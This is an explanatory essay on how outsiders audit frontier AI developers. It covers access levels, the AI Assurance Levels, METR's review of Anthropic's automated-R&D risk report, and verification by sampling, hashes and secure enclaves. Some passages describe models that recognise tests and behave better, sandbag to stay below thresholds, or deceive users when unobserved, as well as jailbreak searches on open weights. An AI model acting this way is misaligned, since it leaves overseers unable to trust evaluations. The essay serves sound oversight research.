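An assessor can find failures by querying a model but can't prove that it has none. Suppose an assessor asks 10,000 dangerous questions, picked at random from those that real users ask, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%, so the assessor can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.03%. But if users ask 10 million such questions, the model could still answer about 3,000 of them.

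Even this result assumes that people ask questions at random. An attacker searches for a wording that works, and the assessor's 10,000 questions may include nothing like it.

An assessor with only black-box access can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effect of the filters around it. If the product refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The difference may not matter to a customer, but it matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filters.

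*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that it works for any kind of model, puts fewer secrets at risk, and shows how the system would behave in practice. This is a good argument for a hiring tool, because its scores are what harm an applicant, but it is weaker for dangerous abilities, because a model's behaviour in practice depends on who is using it and how hard they try. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

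### What deeper access adds

An assessor with white-box access can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use this to search efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards. These inputs often look like gibberish, so a person typing questions would be unlikely to find them. Such attacks matter even for a product that outsiders can only query. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

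Retraining can show whether a developer removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Developers need to know which they have done if they let customers retrain the model or worry that it could be stolen.

Reading a model's internals is less reliable. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adjust its answers to suit the user's politics. An assessor could compare thousands of answers, or could build a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can detect them, the model probably isn't using that information, but a failed attempt may only mean that the classifier was poor. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

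Information from outside the model, such as code, training data and test records, saves assessors time and reveals things that no test of the model could. Setting up a good retraining experiment can take weeks or months, but less if assessors can use the developer's existing code. Researchers who had access to widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked. In the biological weapons example, the company had left out an earlier run in which the model had better tools. The firm could not have learned about that run by examining the model's weights, but it might have found it in the company's test records.

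### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had received only black-box access and limited documents. By January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in Britain and the United States and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research had received more than this in a few pilots. The pilots involved some chains of thought, versions of models with fewer safeguards, a limited set of internal documents, private written statements from companies and one staff interview.

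Most assessors still had the same access as the public. Those who could test a model before its launch rarely got it more than a few weeks ahead. Developers gave very little access to model internals and rarely if ever let outsiders see training data. The embedded evaluations agreed in late 2026 are an attempt to give assessors more access.

Assessors often had trouble even with simple querying. They faced strict limits on the number of queries, and software faults appeared only after hours of testing. Some developers updated a model during the test, or switched to a weaker version when their computers were busy, without telling anyone. An assessor who doesn't know about such a change can't say which model the results describe. Companies also often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the assessor's questions. Training on them could make them useless for testing the next model.

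### Why testing the final model falls short

A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Its staff may connect the model to tools that the public version can't use. A test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent harm from internal use, and it usually covers a different version from the one staff have been using.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. They describe several ways this can happen:

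- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier internal version or one made for a particular customer goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the same model behaves differently.
- The parts are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it can take a long series of actions with other software.
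- The company protects its public product well but not the computers that store the weights. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

The error can also make a company look worse than it is, because strong controls may keep the risk from an alarming model low.

Those controls depend on the company's procedures. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests is little use if a salesperson can have it switched off for an important customer. An assessor has to read the approval records and ask the people who sign them to find out whether this is possible, because more testing of the filter wouldn't reveal it.

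### When a model recognises a test

Test scenarios can look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. It may also deliberately perform worse to stay below a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. Both behaviours undermine the argument that black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice.

A hypothetical example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can distort a result. The model deceives users in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the assessor's test conversations.

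observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised) = 5% × 0.2 = 1%

Running more tests of the same kind would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong figure. Reading the model's chains of thought helps if the model sometimes writes that it suspects a test. Suppose it does so in 60% of the conversations, and the assessor discards those. The measured rate then rises from 1% to 1% ÷ 0.4 = 2.5%. This is still half the true rate of 5%, because the model recognised another 20% of all the tests without mentioning it.

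Sandbagging would affect the biological weapons test similarly. The model succeeded in 4% of attempts, but neither the firm nor the company could tell from that score whether it was deliberately underperforming.

Assessors can make tests more realistic, compare the results with records of real use, or retrain the model to bring out abilities it has hidden. All three require more access than the ability to query the model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that very sophisticated plans by AI systems to undermine an audit seemed at least a few months away. Those few months have passed, so an auditor now needs a reason to believe that the model isn't undermining the audit.

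### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

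The authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Everything the company does | Everything, including whether the hardware and monitoring are genuine |
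| **Access** | Queries to several versions, chains of thought, filters on or off, a few internal documents, some interviews | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, full safety documents, staff in several departments | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice |
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
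| **Taken on trust** | Most of what the company says | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring and hardware work as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks |
| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Carelessness, selective reporting of results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
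| **Rough cost** | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

In the biological weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor could turn the filters off, and so would avoid the worst gap in the original contract. But the auditor would probably not hear about the run with better tools unless the company mentioned it.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads a sample of its logs. If the logs cover 200 runs and the auditor picks 20 at random, the auditor has a 10% chance of finding one run that the company left out of its report. If the company picks the 20, the auditor may have no chance of finding it. An AAL-3 auditor can read all the logs, and would miss the run only if the company had gone to great lengths to hide it. AAL-4 is for a company that might do that, for instance by running the test on computers it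 never declared.

A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that the company's safeguards are terrible. "Frontier AI Auditing" predicts that most published conclusions will be favourable, because companies will have a chance to fix problems before the report comes out. Fixing them is good for safety, but readers won't learn how careless the company had been unless the report also describes the problems it fixed.

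### Which levels are possible now

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. They also write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist, and that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. Although an auditor who takes most of the company's statements at face value seems some way from "rigorous" verification, AAL-1 work still provides evidence that a self-assessment can't.

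The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that in the past year had a system within three months of the state of the art. It projected that AAL-2 would become achievable in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

They say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They think AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates are uncertain and depend on large investments starting soon. The main obstacle is showing that the auditor has seen everything, since an employee could carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers would help, but they also want cryptographic and hardware checks that don't yet work at the necessary scale. They think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary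 to verify an agreement between the United States and China, since neither side would trust the other's claims.

### Objections to the scheme

The authors say their cost estimates are very uncertain. If their estimate for AAL-2 is roughly right, the cost would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois will require to hire an auditor. They would reserve the higher levels for greater risks. They hope automation will make audits cheaper, but expect that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power.

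Delay is a harder problem, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and a company may change its product every week. The authors propose checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. An auditor might examine the company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to watch for daily changes. This is sensible, but it requires agreement on how big a change must be before the auditor looks again, and the authors say no such agreement exists.

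Every auditor with deep access is another person who could leak or steal the developer's secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, or run tests remotely without being able to copy the model's weights. Even with remote access, someone could reconstruct the weights from some of the numbers an auditor might request. Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks and dividing the most sensitive material among several auditors so that nobody sees it all.

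Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies constantly recruit one another's researchers. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about trade secrets, but it is less convincing about foreign spies, because each auditor is another person they could target. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt that a company could enforce its security rules on auditors as firmly as on its own staff without legal backing.

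Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Apollo Research has about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts help with such an audit if they disclose their shares, but not lead it. They also propose accrediting auditors, training academics, and having large professional firms work with small specialist ones. They think this could provide broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance, but concede that auditors couldn't immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level.

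Rapid growth in auditing also carries a risk. Brundage, the paper's lead author, worries in *The Launch of AVERI* about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. AVERI, the non-profit he co-founded to promote frontier AI auditing, plans some pilot audits. Several of his co-authors on the paper work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from greater demand for assessments, and five AI companies have offered AVERI free use of their models. These interests conflict with one another, and they are a reason to want evidence for the scheme from people outside it.

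Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it may lead regulators and the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly. Grading audits could increase this risk if a company announced that it had "passed an AAL-1 audit" and readers mistook this for a safety certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its level, its scope and anything the auditor left out. They also propose that the conclusion lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly, and that an independent body inspect the auditors' work.

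These rules would help with honest misunderstandings, but they don't fill a gap in the levels. An AAL measures how thoroughly the auditor looked, while the auditor's conclusion also depends on the standard the company had to meet. The paper acknowledges that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI yet. Brundage calls AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations that his colleagues helped write, an early "bronze standard". Until better criteria exist, auditors will often have to rely on the company's own policies, as they will in Illinois, and even an AAL-4 auditor may then confirm only that a company kept to a lenient threshold. Auditors who report an assurance level should therefore also say who wrote the criteria and whether they think the criteria are strict enough.

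## How an outsider reviews a developer's written case for safety

An outsider who can't repeat a frontier developer's tests can still look for flaws in its argument. The developer does the testing and writes a risk report explaining how much risk it thinks its models pose and why. A reviewer reads the report along with some of the private evidence behind it, questions the developer, and publishes an opinion. This costs much less than repeating the tests, and it makes the developer commit to reasons that others can challenge. But the developer still chooses what to argue and supplies most of the evidence.

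METR has reviewed several reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) both concern the risk that a model would sabotage an organisation that uses it. In the second, METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed five pages on whether AI could take over research and development (R&D).

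### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic worries that if AI could automate R&D, some technologies might advance fast enough to upset the balance of power between nations. AI systems with dangerous goals might also use the new technologies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low".

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not fully automate AI research because it could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. AI research is the field Anthropic knows best, and the company treats it as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the model could not automate those either.

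Anthropic's tests gave this argument little support. The model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, above Anthropic's cutoff of 0.6, so Anthropic could no longer use this test to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. On another internal set, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but had low confidence in this.

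That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

### How METR graded it

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses five claims along three dimensions:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that it could easily have resolved.
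- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic was as confident as the evidence justified.
- **Agreement:** whether METR believes the claim, using Anthropic's evidence and anything else it knows.

METR also grades each problem by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, while a critical issue would make METR seriously disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. These are the grades in the updated version of its review:

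| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
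| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure that the model lacks this ability, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR was unsure whether the model's inability to automate research was enough to make the risk low, but it agreed for other reasons that the risk was very low.

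### The survey of 16 employees

The survey's most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Suppose all 16 put the chance at 40%. They would all choose the lowest answer, and Anthropic could report that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But few people would call a 40% chance "very low". METR graded this as a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting staff enter any percentage.

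Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had counted this person when it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

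METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but METR might well have missed the problem at a less candid company.

METR saw a minor issue in Anthropic's decision to contact the five employees whose survey answers implied more risk. Staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though METR, which had only summaries of the conversations, saw no sign of strong pressure. Even without pressure, the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. Some of the other 11 employees may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, but Anthropic didn't follow up with them.

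The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Staff could see from the title and opening sentence that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy. The main question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording and the small number of respondents as minor issues.

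METR was more concerned about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of people's own estimates. It particularly doubted that employees who had spent little time using a model could say what it might do with better tools. Surveying more employees wouldn't fix this, because they could all make the same mistake.

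### Gaps in the reasoning

METR thought AI would probably automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic had not argued for this. METR suggested comparing AI with human experts in several fields, or asking experts who had tried to automate their own work. It did not investigate the point deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

It also objected that AI could make research much faster without fully automating it. For example, people might still choose the direction of the research while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. A model that can't replace a researcher could therefore still contribute to the danger that Anthropic describes.

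Anthropic was in a poor position to dismiss this objection, since its own recommendations for the industry cover AI that can "otherwise dramatically accelerate" research. In the survey, staff estimated that the model had made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. These estimates may be badly wrong, for the reasons METR gives, and doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. But Anthropic relied on its employees' judgment that the model can't replace a colleague, so it should also explain why their productivity estimates aren't a cause for concern.

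### Why METR agreed anyway

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic also privately shared the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring of progress, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR thought this material was meaningful evidence of lower risk, but still not enough.

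METR filled the gap in the developer's case with outside evidence. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, including on long software tasks. The model had also been in public use for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

This approach seems sensible, and it shows why a reviewer should grade the argument separately from its conclusion. If METR could only have given a pass or a fail, a pass would have hidden the survey's faults and a fail would have suggested that the model was dangerous.

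But the months of public use came after Anthropic released the model, so they can't show that the company had enough evidence when it decided to release it. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if Anthropic had not provided it. Public use is also weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies, where AI research would probably be automated first and outsiders might not hear about it.

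The same approach will be harder to use for a new model, because a reviewer who has to judge it before its release can't draw on months of public experience with it. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covers.

### Dates, a veto and two versions

The review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared a document of non-public evidence with a small METR team. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It delivered the finished review on 27 April and published it on 8 May.

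METR and Anthropic had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement, under which Anthropic checked the review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could have told readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, but it wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. The agreement let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto less worrying, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared. OpenAI's published contract extracts contain no such permission.

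METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it free access to their models. So Anthropic couldn't pay METR for a favourable review, but METR still needs the company's cooperation to review it again.

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as Anthropic published it, while the updated version assumes that Anthropic will make two corrections. Anthropic would state that a survey participant never directly answered the main question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools, as in the survey.

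The original version lists a significant issue with the adequacy of information, because Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR removed the issue from the updated version before Anthropic published the correction. Removing it gives a developer a reason to fix its mistakes, but a reader who sees only the updated version sees a better grade based on an expected change. METR (2026) recommended reading the original and promised a further review if the published changes affected its opinion.

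Both corrections concern the report's wording. Anthropic could make them without questioning any more employees, and they would not make the survey better evidence.

### When Anthropic has to get a review

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

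A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a weak argument that it hasn't could exempt the company from review, much as Canadian departments are exempt if they score low on a questionnaire they fill out themselves.

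In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The policy's threshold concerns progress in AI abilities, which may not speed up as much as the company's own work. An outsider would reasonably want to check how Anthropic estimated both.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not done so for the August report. The commentary urges the Trust to request one next time.

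When a full review is required, the terms are better than those METR had in the spring. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report almost unredacted, and they also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether those redactions hide anything important to a disagreement. They must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. However, the policy asks for their comments within 30 days, and METR took 52 days to finish its review of five pages.

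### Reviewing the method before the result

METR began its review after Anthropic had published the risk report, so METR could change what Anthropic wrote but not the tests behind it. OpenAI brought in outsiders earlier for its gpt-oss retraining tests, and gave them records of the model's attempts and details of the method before it settled on the final procedure. OpenAI would like to use such methodology reviews elsewhere, including for tests that outsiders lack the equipment to run.

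An early review is more useful for getting the evidence right. If somebody had checked Anthropic's survey before the staff saw it, adding a "<1%" option would have been easy. But reviewers who help to design a test may find it harder to criticise the results, and OpenAI decided which of its reviewers' recommendations to accept. A developer could use one group to improve the method and another to judge the finished argument, if it can find enough qualified people.

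### Checking whether a company keeps its promises

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. Anthropic's policy now promises a compliance review about once a year, covering its main procedural commitments but not "substantive outcomes". Illinois law will require a similar check from 2028.

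In the paper's simplest version, an accounting firm reads documents such as published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most ambitious version, accountants and AI experts also interview staff and examine technical systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

Homewood and colleagues expect staff to follow the rules more carefully if they know a reviewer is coming, and think some may tell a reviewer about problems they have hidden from senior managers. Others may stay silent because they fear retaliation or don't want to delay a release that would make them money. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews to encourage people to speak.

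Vague promises are harder to check. The paper quotes a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions. The company complies with this whether or not it asks an expert. Homewood and colleagues recommend that developers replace such clauses with conditions that trigger a specific action, and that reviewers list the promises too vague to check.

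A compliance reviewer could easily have missed the problems that METR found. Anthropic's current policy requires it to describe its evidence, explain its reasoning and have its chief executive approve the report. Anthropic could meet these requirements and still base its conclusion on a survey in which the lowest answer was "<50%". METR's kind of review can also miss problems, because a reviewer who reads only the argument may not learn that staff ignored a safety procedure.

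### Evidence that never reaches the reviewer

A careful reader can notice that a type of evidence is missing but can't tell what it would have shown. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic track how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on AI research, because these measures might reveal an acceleration in progress sooner.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a flaw in its safeguards either. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These filters are meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, among other things. The gap must have begun by September 2025, months before Anthropic described the filters in its February report. METR did not review that part of the report, but no reviewer could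 have found the gap by reading a description written by people who were unaware of it. Someone would have had to test the filters or examine their records.

The developer may also have evidence that it doesn't share, and that evidence might change the conclusion. In the biological weapons example, a risk report that omitted the run with better tools could have looked sound and clear to a reviewer. A reviewer of a risk report starts from the developer's account. METR took a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and assessed risks at four companies itself.

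A developer could reduce this problem by giving reviewers a list of every test and survey it ran on the model, including those it abandoned, and letting them choose which original records to see. In METR's case, those records might have included the messages to the five employees. Reviewers would still have to trust that the list was complete and that nobody had altered the records.

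## Technical checks that the evidence is genuine

An assessor who relies on a developer's test results assumes that the developer ran the test, ran it on the model it named, and reported the answers unaltered. If the conclusion is about a product, the assessor also assumes that customers get the same model. Computer scientists have developed ways to check these assumptions without taking the developer's word for everything. The least demanding checks need little more than a random sample and some computing time, while the most demanding can take dozens of times as much computing as the test itself.

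### Re-running a random sample

The developer hands over its list of results, and the assessor picks some at random, runs those tests again and compares the answers. If a share f of the results is false and the assessor re-runs k of them:

chance of catching at least one false result ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a developer reports 10,000 results and has falsified 5% of them. An assessor who re-runs 59 of them, less than 1% of the total, has a chance of 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%, of catching at least one false result. If only 1% of the results are false, the assessor needs about 300 re-runs for the same confidence, and a developer that altered a single decisive result would almost certainly go undetected. A body that re-checks a sample of auditors' work can use the same formula.

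The formula assumes that repeating a test always exposes a false result. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so genuine answers also change between runs, and the assessor has to allow for some differences. If that allowance lets half of the false results through, an assessor who does 59 re-runs catches the developer only 78% of the time, and needs 119 to reach 95%.

*DiFR* (2025) reduces this variation by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed (the number that fixes every random choice). The checker then compares each token with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. Small rounding differences between computers remain, but the method can still distinguish a model from a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits each. Given 300 tokens from each, it would rate the rounded version as the more suspicious one over 99.9% of the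 time.

The assessor still has to trust that the model used for the re-runs is the one the developer originally tested, and that the list is complete.

### Committing to a model in advance

A developer can identify a specific model by publishing a hash of its weights, a short string that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Computing the hash takes almost no time or money. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. An assessor who later receives a file from the developer can compute its hash and confirm that it matches the published one.

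A developer can also commit to its test transcripts by publishing a hash of them before the assessor chooses which tests to re-run, so that it can't rewrite the chosen transcripts afterwards.

A hash doesn't show that the developer ever ran the file, and it covers only the data that was hashed. A company that provides a hash of its model's weights can still change its filters or the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. A hash can also change for legitimate reasons. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the rounded model has a different hash from the model the assessor tested.

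*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to check the provider's daily service against its commitment. The provider publishes a hash of the model and, with every answer, commits to the scores the model gave its possible next words. An auditor then checks a random selection of answers. The provider can't adjust the scores to suit the audit because it commits to them before it knows which answers the auditor will pick.

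### Testing which model answers

An assessor can also check whether a provider has substituted a different model without the provider's help. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The assessor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates how likely the differences between the two sets of answers would be if both came from the same model. The result can be evidence for or against a substitution, but it can't prove either.

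Detecting a substituted model is harder because honest providers run the same model on different hardware and with different settings, so a test that is too sensitive would flag them all. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. It stayed within the paper's limit on false alarms for all 26 honest services in the main comparison. With a few hundred test requests, costing cents, it could detect a provider that sent only 10% of requests to another model.

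*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested complete substitution by replacing each of 16 models with every other one, a total of 240 pairings, using 250 requests per audit. In every pairing, even between models from the same family, the average evidence against the service was stronger than when it supplied the model it claimed.

Researchers have also used such tests on real resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that, on two sets of test questions, one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinct from those of OpenAI's own service. The study warns against treating a pass as a certificate, since the test compares only the answers it samples.

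Resellers are easier to check than developers, because an outsider can use the developer's official service as the trusted copy. An assessor who suspects the developer may have no independent copy to compare with. A developer that recognised an assessor's account could also give it a different model from the one ordinary customers get, so even accurate test results would be for the wrong model. Assessors can make this harder by querying through ordinary accounts or checking answers that customers have already received.

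### Testing inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. In hardware attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records.

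Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to let a developer and an auditor work together when neither wants to show the other its secrets:

1. The enclave starts up and produces a signed statement of its software, which both sides check.
2. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test questions and the marking code.
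4. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log before it answers.

Anyone who trusts the hardware can then confirm that this test produced this result on this model, and a customer can confirm that the same model wrote a particular reply. The method can also handle rounded weights, because an enclave does the rounding and signs a statement that links the old hash to the new one.

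The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. It ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion rounded weights at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the unrounded model on an ordinary GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, 100,000 tokens cost about 48 times as much in the enclave ($5.80) as on the GPU ($0.12). Their reported figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary CPU without an enclave. The rounded model also scored lower on a general knowledge test (51.4% against 58.9%).

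Those figures are already out of date, because enclaves can now use GPUs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered confidential questions inside an enclave with an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that had not been given to any model before. Staff at AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage co-founded, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions on the same model.

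A 2024 trial by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic had used GPT-2, a small, old public model, and five rows of test data, so testing a commercial model on secret questions is progress. Such testing also offers a way to keep hidden benchmark questions from the developer. Trask and colleagues say that the enclave slows computing by less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article and reporting no measurement of their own. They found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the hardware.

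### Who vouches for the enclave

The attestation is useful only if the software it describes is trustworthy. A program inside an enclave could still copy the questions and send them out, so both sides need to inspect the code or restrict what it can do. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data anywhere.

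The Google pilot did not fully achieve this. Replacing all of Google's private code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of it would be neither inspected nor restricted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code. Google supplied both the model and the cloud computer, and its own service signed and verified the computer's attestation.

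An assessor who distrusted Google would have had to rely on it at several points. The paper discloses all of this, and none of it suggests that Google cheated. An outside organisation could take over the verification fairly easily, but it would be harder to inspect the model's software without exposing trade secrets.

Readers have to place some trust in the chip manufacturer, because anyone who obtained its secret keys could forge attestations. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. Repeating the audit makes a false result less likely to go undetected, but it also makes a leak more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one enclave to steal the model or the questions.

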